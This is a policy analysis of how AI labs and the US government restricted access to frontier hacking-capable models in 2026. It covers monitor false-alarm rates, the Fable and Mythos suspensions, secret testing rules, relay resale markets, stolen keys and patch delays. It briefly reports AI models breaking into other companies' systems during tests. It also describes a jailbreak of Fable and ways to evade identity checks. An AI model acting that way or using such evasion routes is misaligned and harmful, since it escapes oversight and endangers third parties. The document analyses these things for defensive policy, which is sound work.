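Even a very accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent people if offenders are rare. A lab might have 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them malicious, and a monitor that catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The monitor would raise 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 12 would be real.

Now suppose the lab introduces identity checks that keep out 80 of the 100 offenders and, for simplicity, none of the honest customers.

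| | Without verification | With verification |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 8% | 2% |
| Malicious accounts missed | 10 | 2 |

The lab is clearly safer, with only two offenders escaping the monitor instead of ten. But its reviewers still check about 1,018 alarms, compared with 1,090 before, and now only one in 57 is real. If the lab judged verification by the share of alarms that are real, it would wrongly conclude that things had got worse.

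The remaining 20 might also be harder to catch, because identity checks should deter careless offenders more than people who can buy convincing documents. The monitor might then catch less than 90% of them. Reviewers who see 56 false alarms for every real one may also start dismissing alarms too quickly.

Stored traffic can help with this. Suppose a second check of each flagged account's past 30 days keeps 90% of the true alarms and clears 99% of the false ones. Without verification, that would leave 81 true alarms and about 10 false ones. With verification, it would leave about 16 true alarms and 10 false ones, which a few reviewers could handle in a day. These figures assume that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, but a security researcher whose work looks suspicious in one request may well look suspicious over a whole month.

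Verification also helps bans last. Without it, the 90 offenders caught in the first example might all open new accounts within a week, and the lab would have to catch them again every week. But it makes mistaken bans last too. If reviewers wrongly banned 1% of the 1,000 innocent people flagged, those ten customers would have to win an appeal to return.

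## When does a government decide who gets access?

A government can control who uses a model if the law gives it power over the lab, or if the lab agrees to do what officials ask. The US government used both routes in June 2026. It used export controls to cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers first. Since then it seems mostly to have tested models that labs volunteered, although it still has a say in who can use Mythos.

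| Model | Dates in 2026 | What the US government did | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 to 30 June | Barred foreign nationals, so Anthropic shut out everyone | Export controls |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 12 to 30 June | The same, but let some US organisations back in on 26 June | Export controls |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | Asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of partners | None |
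| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Before 21 July | Had access before release | None |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October to 10 November | Ran voluntary tests, which Google cited when it limited access | None |

### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It sets up a voluntary system for testing models before release, and the tests cover only hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A model that was very good at virology but poor at hacking would fall outside the system.

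Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public could wait much longer than a month. Breaking Defense (2026) and other outlets described the 30 days as coming before public release.

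The order doesn't allow the government to forbid a release, and it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, concludes that developers keep control over when they launch, but warns that the voluntary terms may spread into government purchasing standards and contracts. A lab that wanted federal customers might then find it hard to decline the terms.

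Breaking Defense pointed out that nobody can opt out of the NSA's part of the order, which requires the agency to build its tests and set the threshold whether or not a particular lab cooperates. However, the order doesn't require labs to do anything when a model is labeled "covered", so a lab could refuse to share one without violating it.

Another part of the order directs officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models "where appropriate". A lab can easily leave such organisations off its own partner list.

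The ban on licensing limits only what the order's section on frontier models authorises. A later clause preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from accessing either model. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

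Export controls normally stop goods or technology from leaving the country, but US rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known time the US has applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. By Anthropic's account, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. That request is dual-use, even though it sounds harmless, and Fable's filters were supposed to keep such help from people Anthropic hadn't vetted.

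Anthropic replied that the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, and Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow one. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models for narrow jailbreaks, it would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

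Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but at least one outside expert agreed with the company. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. Stamos found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. The government's case is harder to assess because, as of 12 June, it had given Anthropic only verbal evidence.

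A ban on foreign nationals is also an odd response to a jailbreak, because the jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. The ban would make more sense if officials were worried about foreign access in particular. The news site Parameter relayed a social media post saying The Verge had reported that China-linked access to Mythos possibly prompted the crackdown. That evidence is thin, and Anthropic's statement mentions only the jailbreak.

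More than a hundred cyber and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, quickly wrote to the administration to object that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

After two weeks of daily talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. According to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, his letter also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. So Anthropic gave the government some role in its later launches as part of getting permission to redeploy Mythos 5.

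Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions, returned first, while Fable stayed offline. This order is understandable because Mythos was going only to a short list of US organisations that defend critical infrastructure, while Fable's safety depended on filters that the government doubted.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the reported technique. Anthropic restored access the next day, starting with its own apps and developer platform. Customers had been able to use Fable for three days before losing access for nearly three weeks.

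### Could Anthropic have checked nationality?

Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that the "net effect" of the order was that the company had to disable the models for everyone to ensure compliance. Press reports explained the worldwide shutdown by saying that Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from Americans in real time, but the statement doesn't give that reason.

The explanation seems to have expanded as news outlets repeated it. On 13 June the Inquirer's *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said it had no practical alternative because the directive was so broad. Parameter then attributed a more specific claim to Anthropic, that it couldn't authenticate nationality during individual API sessions. By 27 June The Next Web (2026) stated as fact that Anthropic "could not distinguish foreign nationals from domestic users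 in real time".

Anthropic confirmed the claim on 30 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the shutdown happened because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The press had the reason right, but the evidence for it comes from this later post. Reporters may have heard it from Anthropic earlier or worked it out themselves.

Anthropic had been checking some users' identity documents since April, but those checks wouldn't have solved the problem. Suppose the American founder of a 400-person software company in Texas has shown Anthropic a passport. Anthropic would know the founder's nationality and the company's address, but not that an engineer in the Austin office is French.

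A list of supported countries doesn't help, because it is based on where people are. It would let in the French engineer in Austin and, if it allowed only the United States, keep out an American colleague working from Paris. Anthropic's ownership rule wouldn't help either, since their company is entirely American.

Anthropic could ask all 400 employees for documents, but many documents don't show whether someone is a foreign national. A driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship, and a French passport doesn't show whether its holder is also American or has a green card. Ordinary export rules treat green-card holders much like citizens, but Anthropic's description of the directive refers to "any foreign national" and includes no exception for them, so the company might also have had to decide what to do about permanent residents.

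Greenberg Traurig warns that a business may also need to control indirect access through internal tools, autonomous agents and anything else that sends prompts to a restricted model. If the Texas company's help desk runs on Fable, a Canadian contractor who asks it a question uses Fable without an account. Only the company could trace all these connections, and doing so would take time.

With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have reopened Fable to businesses that certified which of their staff were American, though it would have had to rely on those businesses to certify this accurately. Anthropic faced the same difficulty with its own workforce, since the directive also shut out the foreign engineers who worked on the models.

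### GPT-5.6's approved customers

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. The administration did not order the company to do so. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

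OpenAI announced the preview on 26 June, the day Lutnick cleared the partial return of Mythos. In a memo to staff, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", as Park reports on the news site Forkast. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the participants as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI passed on a list of names. The memo is probably the better guide, because Altman had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's role to employees.

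Park wrongly presents the restriction as a direct result of the June order. The order didn't require anyone to limit a release, and the framework it called for didn't exist yet. OpenAI made the same point in its post, describing the preview as a short-term step while it helped the administration develop that framework.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models in the series, below the Critical level for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and parts of an exploit but didn't build a complete working attack by itself. So the government was restricting a model that OpenAI was prepared to release, based on its own scale.

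OpenAI objected to making such a process the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It complied with the request because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks. GPT-5.6 was generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

OpenAI could legally have refused the officials' request, but its decision was arguably not entirely voluntary. When they made the request, a government order was keeping a rival's flagship model offline, and the rival had launched that model without the government's agreement.

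### The framework that only participants can read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official saying the framework was complete by the deadline. On 4 August, officials went through it with staff from companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The administration didn't plan to show it to anyone else.

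Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that nothing in the order requires publication. The order does classify the tests, which is easy to defend because a lab could train a model to hide its abilities on tests it had seen, and the questions might show an attacker which systems are weak. But these reasons don't apply to the rules of the procedure, such as who can become a trusted partner, how long a decision takes, or whether a company can appeal.

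*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said the framework would exclude open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Axios couldn't determine whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

Businesses struggled to learn the rules for trusted-partner status, which The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described in September as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

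Because the rules are secret, outsiders can only look at releases for signs that labs are using them. GPT-6 Astra came out about a month after officials finished the framework, and Axios attributed its slower launch to OpenAI's own safety testing. If the NSA tested Astra or officials helped choose the first users, the government and OpenAI said little about it publicly. Google was more open in October, when it cited voluntary government testing among its reasons for holding back Gemini 4 Carbon.

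Both launches fit the order's design of a limited preview for defenders followed by a wider release. They also fit what labs were already doing, since Anthropic had started Project Glasswing two months before the order, so it is hard to say how much the framework changed.

On 30 September the White House announced a separate agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised better internal controls and independent audits. The phrase "morally binding" is Trump's, and the administration announced no way to enforce the promises. They cover how companies supervise their models but don't address who may use them.

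### Who decides on Mythos?

In the spring, before the order, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations. It cited national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them all.

By July the administration seemed to want more control. CNBC's report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people familiar with the matter who said that officials were now choosing which companies could use new frontier models. One said that labs would need explicit government approval for the partners in later rollouts. One source also expected Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, to decide which companies got new models, although the order does not give it that role.

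A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases, and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That accurately describes the June order, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo or Lutnick's letter about Mythos.

The government appears to be closely involved with the most dangerous uses and much less with ordinary defensive ones. Mythos 5.1 went only to US organisations at first, and the government helps to review applications for Specialized Access, the top level of Anthropic's security programme. But Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest level within two days, which leaves officials little time to consider each applicant.

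### What the law requires

The European Union treats staged access as one safety measure that a developer may choose. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter lists staged access as an example of a suitable measure. A developer might offer API access only to vetted users, then widen it gradually as it learns how people use the model.

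Because these are examples, a lab could follow the code without checking customers' identities if its other safeguards were strong enough. European officials don't choose the vetted users either. The code covers more dangers than the US order, including biological weapons and loss of control over a model. The AI Act itself lets the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is roughly the power that the US government improvised from export controls.

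No US rule discussed so far requires labs to verify their customers in general. The June order doesn't mention identity checks, and neither do the September commitments as Duball describes them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it lets them choose their customers.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed the nearest thing to a general identity rule. It would have made US cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained powerful AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was aimed at people who rent computing power, so it wouldn't have covered someone who only sends questions to Claude or ChatGPT. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, which President Biden had issued.

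The Fable directive came closer than any of these to legally requiring identity checks for API users, although it never used the term. For 18 days, Anthropic could lawfully have served Fable only to people it knew weren't foreign nationals. Congress is unlikely to provide a clearer rule soon. Duball reports that lawmakers remain at an impasse on AI and that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

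### Should the state control access?

Labs profit from releasing a model, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who never bought it. This is the usual reason for regulating a dangerous product. Anthropic wrote in its statement protesting the suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Officials also know things about foreign hackers that a company can't find out, and they can ask the NSA to use that knowledge to test a model.

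Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened the case for outside inspection of AI labs more than the case for approving their users. Forlini (2026) notes in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI's models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July and that Anthropic had confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models. Anthropic's models did this during the company's own tests, so choosing customers more carefully would not have prevented those break-ins.

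Much of the criticism concerns how the government used its power. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic wanted a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts, but in June it received a letter late on a Friday afternoon.

Without published rules, favouritism is also hard to rule out. O'Brien reports that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, that Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and that Anthropic had sued. The same administration then sent Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request. One innocent explanation is that Fable was already public and GPT-5.6 wasn't, so officials had time to ask OpenAI. But a company in Anthropic's position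 cannot check whether it was treated the same as its rivals.

Choosing trusted partners raises a related worry, because any list favours those on it, whoever draws it up. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the fact sheet for the order, says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". OpenAI had used almost the same words in April to criticise small partner lists.

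Critics of the secrecy came from across the political spectrum. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, objected to keeping the testing framework from the public. An article on the site of the AI Now Institute, which is usually critical of the industry, said that what had leaked didn't seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the large companies that have read the rules can prepare for them while smaller ones can't. This last criticism seems the most practical. A start-up training its first powerful model would benefit from knowing what the government will ask for, and publishing the procedure wouldn't reveal the test questions.

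Government control also delays access for the security teams that staged release is meant to help, and the delay grows with every week officials spend on a model. This objection is weaker against a short preview than against the Fable suspension, which took a model away from people who had already started to rely on it.

The hardest objection to answer is that the controls don't reach all capable models. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC reported had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, responded, "This is how you lose the AI race." The US government can't make a Chinese lab wait 30 days, and according to the leaked account it decided not to test open-weight models at all. This may be because, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, these models didn't yet match the best American ones. But a lab can withdraw a model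 like Fable within hours, as Anthropic did, while nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If anything, testing before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models than for those the framework covers.

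## How well do staged release and verification keep misuse out?

Staged release and verification probably make some misuse slower and more expensive, but no public evidence shows how much they prevent. They don't keep every unwanted user out. Outsiders reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and resellers in China openly sell access to Claude for a fraction of the official price.

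### What would count as success?

A lab that restricts a model may want fewer harmful uses, slower and more expensive ones, or ones that it can catch and trace to a person. Public evidence covers these goals unevenly:

| Goal | Evidence that would settle it | What was public in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer harmful uses | The amount of misuse with and without the restriction | Counts of banned accounts and of exploited flaws, with nothing to compare them with |
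| Slower or more expensive misuse | What attackers pay for a given ability, and how long they wait for it | Resale prices and the release dates of rival models |
| Misuse caught and traced | The share of misuse that a lab detects and can link to a person | Cases that labs chose to publish |

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that number would rise if misuse increased or if Anthropic got better at spotting it. Threat reports cover only the misuse a lab noticed, so they can't show what share it missed.

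Tests of the safeguards are more informative. The Hacker News describes one in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 50 hacking tasks at different levels of access. Without vetted access, the safeguards blocked every task on the first prompt. With Defense Access, the lowest tier for vetted users, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and Claude completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards.

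The filters stop people who ask directly, but a Red Team account gives its holder the model's full ability on such tasks, so preventing misuse depends heavily on who is really using the vetted accounts. The results don't show how well an ordinary user would do by disguising the requests.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since launch day. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents its reporters had seen.

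*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member's job at an Anthropic contractor helped the rest of the group reach the model. The group reportedly hadn't used Mythos for cyberattacks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, the company had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems. The group didn't need to reach those systems to use the model, so this finding is less reassuring than it sounds.

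Anthropic had vetted the partner organisations, but the group got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so better vetting of partners wouldn't have stopped it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* concludes that labs shouldn't rely on a vendor's environment instead of technical controls, which seems right. If Anthropic had checked each user's permission on every call to the model, it would probably have blocked the members who had none.

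Anthropic may also have failed to detect the access. Its statement refers to "a report", which suggests it learned of the access from journalists, although it could have known earlier without saying so. Either way, the group apparently used one of the world's most closely restricted models for two weeks.

It is less clear what Anthropic changed. It didn't say in its first statements whether it had cut the group off. In June, it began requiring each new Glasswing partner to meet its security requirements before getting access, but it didn't mention the incident in the announcement, and a rule for partners doesn't cover contractors. The conditions it set for Red Team Access in October, such as background checks and company-controlled devices, address the problem more directly, but they too apply to customers rather than contractors.

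### Resold and borrowed accounts

Resale happens on a much larger scale. The proxy services that distillers use, also called relays, sell access to ordinary customers too. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays from eight days of scans and later raised the count to more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, so a lab can't stop the trade by blocking one hosting company.

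Resellers of model access do little to hide their business. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers who advertise on GitHub and shopping sites and forward requests through accounts registered abroad.

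Most of the buyers are probably not dangerous. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) found that they include professors, students, hobbyists and software developers who want a better model than they can get legally. The study draws on informal conversations and desk research, so it doesn't show how many belong to each group. Team Cymru, which couldn't read any prompts, found 17 relays that sent Anthropic's API 58 times as much data as they got back. This could come from large-scale automated querying, but coding agents also send much more data than they receive, because they send long files and conversations and may get back only a few lines of code.

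A real person can pass the identity check at sign-up while somebody else sends the requests from that account. Even a live selfie doesn't prevent this, because Qian reports that intermediaries recruit people in lower-income countries to pass such checks for others.

Since then, Anthropic has tied Claude's hidden reasoning to the account that produced it, which makes a pool of interchangeable accounts less useful to distillers. Team Cymru has given the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies. Blocking those addresses should disrupt the trade at least until the operators move.

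If a relay really forwards a request to Claude, Anthropic still runs the model and its filters still check the request, so Qian goes too far in writing that American labs don't control inference (the running of the model) for a relay's customers. But the lab can no longer tell those customers apart, connect one person's requests over time, or make a ban last. A relay therefore helps someone who spreads a suspicious project over many harmless-looking questions far more than someone who asks for an exploit outright.

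Customers may not get the model they paid for, either. Qian cites researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, who audited 17 such services and found that many swapped models. On a medical test, "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% through one relay and about 84% through Google's official API. Relay operators can also keep everything their customers type. A criminal who buys access this way risks getting a weaker model and leaving a record that the operator could use for blackmail.

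### Stolen keys and logins

Stolen API keys and login sessions let thieves skip the identity checks. Infostealers, a site that covers password-stealing malware, cites data from the security company Hudson Rock on more than 30,000 stolen corporate credentials for OpenAI services. Many of them may no longer work, so the number is a better measure of how exposed companies are than of how often thieves get in. The site also describes an established market for accounts that somebody else has already verified.

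In these cases the identity check worked, but account security failed afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with stricter login rules for their security programmes, such as Anthropic's seven-day limit on API keys.

Under the seven-day rule, the criminals who used one victim's key for about three weeks could have used it for a week at most, and for three or four days on average if they stole it at a random moment. They could still have stolen the next key the same way. The rule also protects only members of the programme, so an ordinary business with a long-lived key is as exposed as before.

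### What a small preview can teach

If one account in 10,000 would misuse a model, the chance that a preview with n accounts includes at least one such account is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n. Vetted users are less likely to misuse the model, so the last column uses a rate of one in 100,000.

| Accounts in the preview | Chance of at least one misuser, at 1 in 10,000 | The same, at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
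| 20, as with GPT-5.6 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 200, as with Project Glasswing from June | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 26% |

A preview with 20 or 200 accounts will almost certainly involve no deliberate misuse, whether or not the model is safe to release. Even if a lab monitored 200 accounts perfectly and found no misuse, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the misuse rate among similar users is below about 1.5%, which is 150 times the rate assumed here.

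OpenAI can also learn a lot from the same preview about what its filters block by mistake. If GPT-5.6's roughly 20 customers each sent 50 requests a day for 13 days, OpenAI would have had about 13,000 requests to study. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of them would have produced around 130 complaints, enough to show which kinds of harmless work it stopped. Previews are also a good way to find out what a model can do, since early users try it on real systems that the lab doesn't have.

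A preview can show what a model's filters will block at launch only if the participants resemble the public and use the same filters. Security teams rarely ask about blood tests or biology homework, so a preview limited to them would have given Anthropic little information about the medical questions that Fable 5 blocked at launch.

People who were never approved can also use an approved account. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, so a leak "was bound to happen". If 5,000 people had access and each had a one in 10,000 chance of passing it on, the chance of at least one leak would be 39%, which is well short of certain but very high for a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Lindner also concluded that China must already have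 gained access, but that is a guess, since the reported group had help from an insider.

To find out who wants to misuse a model, and for what, a lab has to let in many more people than it does in a preview. Paid testers can show whether an attack is possible, but not how many people would try it. With GPT-3, for example, OpenAI prepared for disinformation and then found spam for dubious medical products. The first real test of malicious demand therefore comes in the weeks after general release, so a smooth preview doesn't justify relaxing monitoring.

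### How long does a restriction stay useful?

A restriction on a hacking model is useful until attackers can get the same ability somewhere else. Anthropic's June forecast gave rivals 6 to 12 months to catch up, but Mythos Preview's head start began to shrink before that:

| Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement of 7 April | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Outsiders reportedly get access to Mythos Preview |
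| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with filters |
| 17 July | 101 | Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, which CNBC reported had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 |
| 3 September | 149 | OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations |
| 28 October | 204 | Google gives Gemini 4 Carbon to selected defenders |

How long staged release holds off misuse depends on whether an attacker needs a model without safeguards. Rival American labs took about five to seven months to announce comparable models, but they put filters on those too. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards has to look to open-weight developers. One open-weight model, Kimi K3, may have ended the head start after little more than three months, if it is as good at hacking as it reportedly is at other work. CNBC's comparison was general, so the lag in hacking could be much longer.

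Defenders haven't used the time that staged release gives them very efficiently, at least in open-source software. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6% (Anthropic figures quoted by Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629, or 12% (Anthropic public dashboard, 2026).

The November percentage is a little unfair because many of the 5,087 reports were recent. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39% of that batch after more than five months. The true share is probably lower, unless maintainers fixed many flaws without Anthropic noticing.

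These figures are still better than the 217 fixes that VulnCheck counted. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 covers entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas 629 covers every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Neither count includes partners' fixes to their own products, so both describe the part of the industry that is slower to patch.

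Some of the delay occurs before maintainers hear about a flaw. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed. Some of the other 4,147 will be duplicates of known flaws, but many are presumably real weaknesses that went unreported while rivals caught up.

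Others may be finding the same flaws in the meantime. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity noted that duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to about 1,650 in November, and took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing flaws first. If so, attackers could find them too. But Anthropic may have started labeling duplicates more carefully, since such a large jump in two months looks more like a change in record-keeping than a wave of discoveries.

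Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected most to having to take Anthropic's word for the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this by listing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding that the company has reported or plans to report. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprints. Until then, outsiders can't tell how serious the unpatched flaws are.

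Short previews leave even less time for repairs. Anthropic explains that the usual 90 days of secrecy can end early if a patch comes out, but users then still get around 45 days to install it. Google's restricted phase for Carbon lasted 13 days, which was long enough for early users to fix a few urgent problems in their own systems but hardly long enough to get patches installed worldwide. Some reports now get no private period. Since 26 October, the maintainers of curl have coped with the flood of reports by accepting those of low and medium severity only in public, so attackers can read them as soon as anyone else.

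A head start is worth less in biology, because no patch can protect everyone against a new pathogen, and vaccines and better disease surveillance take far longer to put in place than a preview lasts. Restricting a biology model can still keep dangerous help from people who would struggle to find it elsewhere, but only until the restriction is lifted or a comparable model can be downloaded.

### Does gating mainly burden honest users?

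Critics of gating can argue that it hinders honest users more than dishonest ones, since a reseller who fails a check finds another account, while an honest researcher gives up or waits. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

The number of honest customers adds to the burden. If a lab had a million customers and each spent five minutes on an identity check, the total would be about 83,000 hours. If 100 of those customers were malicious, the checks would take more than 800 hours of honest people's time per offender. This could be worth it if the check stopped a serious attack, but the estimate leaves out failed attempts at verification, privacy risks and people who have no acceptable document.

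Qian argues that blocking access rarely stops determined users and instead creates a profitable market for those who can get round the block. Resale prices seem to support this. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found a package offering $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (roughly $60), or about two cents per dollar of credit. Lenhard gives the rate as $0.13, apparently because the price was still in yuan.

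The checks may still cost resellers money despite a price this low, because much of the cost of their supply falls on the labs and on victims of fraud. According to Willison's (2026) summary, their sources include abused free trials, other companies' unprotected support chatbots and sometimes stolen credit cards. Some relays may also make money by selling their customers' conversations, though Qian couldn't verify how common this is.

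The opposing view is that a safeguard doesn't have to be perfect if it makes attacks expensive enough. Whether identity checks do this depends on how many accounts an attacker needs. Qian mentions that dealers in Cambodia and Kenya collected iris scans for the Worldcoin identity project and sold them for under $30 each. If a verified AI account costs the same, an attacker who needs ten would pay less than $300.

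Alibaba's distillation campaign in the spring of 2026 used about 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 1,150 per account. Buying a verified identity for each account at $30 would have added $750,000, or 2.6 cents per exchange. If Anthropic had banned each account after 100 exchanges, the added cost would have been 30 cents per exchange, or $8.6 million for the same amount of data. Identity checks can make distillation much more expensive, but only if the lab also finds and bans accounts quickly.

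A hacker who needs one working exploit would pay $30 to get past a basic identity check, so the check is a weak barrier to that kind of misuse. The filter on an ordinary account stops the hacker. To get the filter removed, the hacker would have to pass as an established testing firm. The hacker could fake the paperwork, but that would take far more time and leave more evidence than buying a stranger's selfie.

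Filters, not identity checks, led at least one would-be misuser, Zhipu, to settle for copying models less capable than Fable.

On balance, the evidence supports strict checks for the few accounts that get dangerous abilities much more than it supports checking everyone who wants a new feature. This is the idea behind differential access, giving defenders more capable tools than the public gets. The studies of resale measure prices, traffic and the quality of what buyers receive, but not how often those buyers do harm, so they can't show that vetted access prevents attacks.

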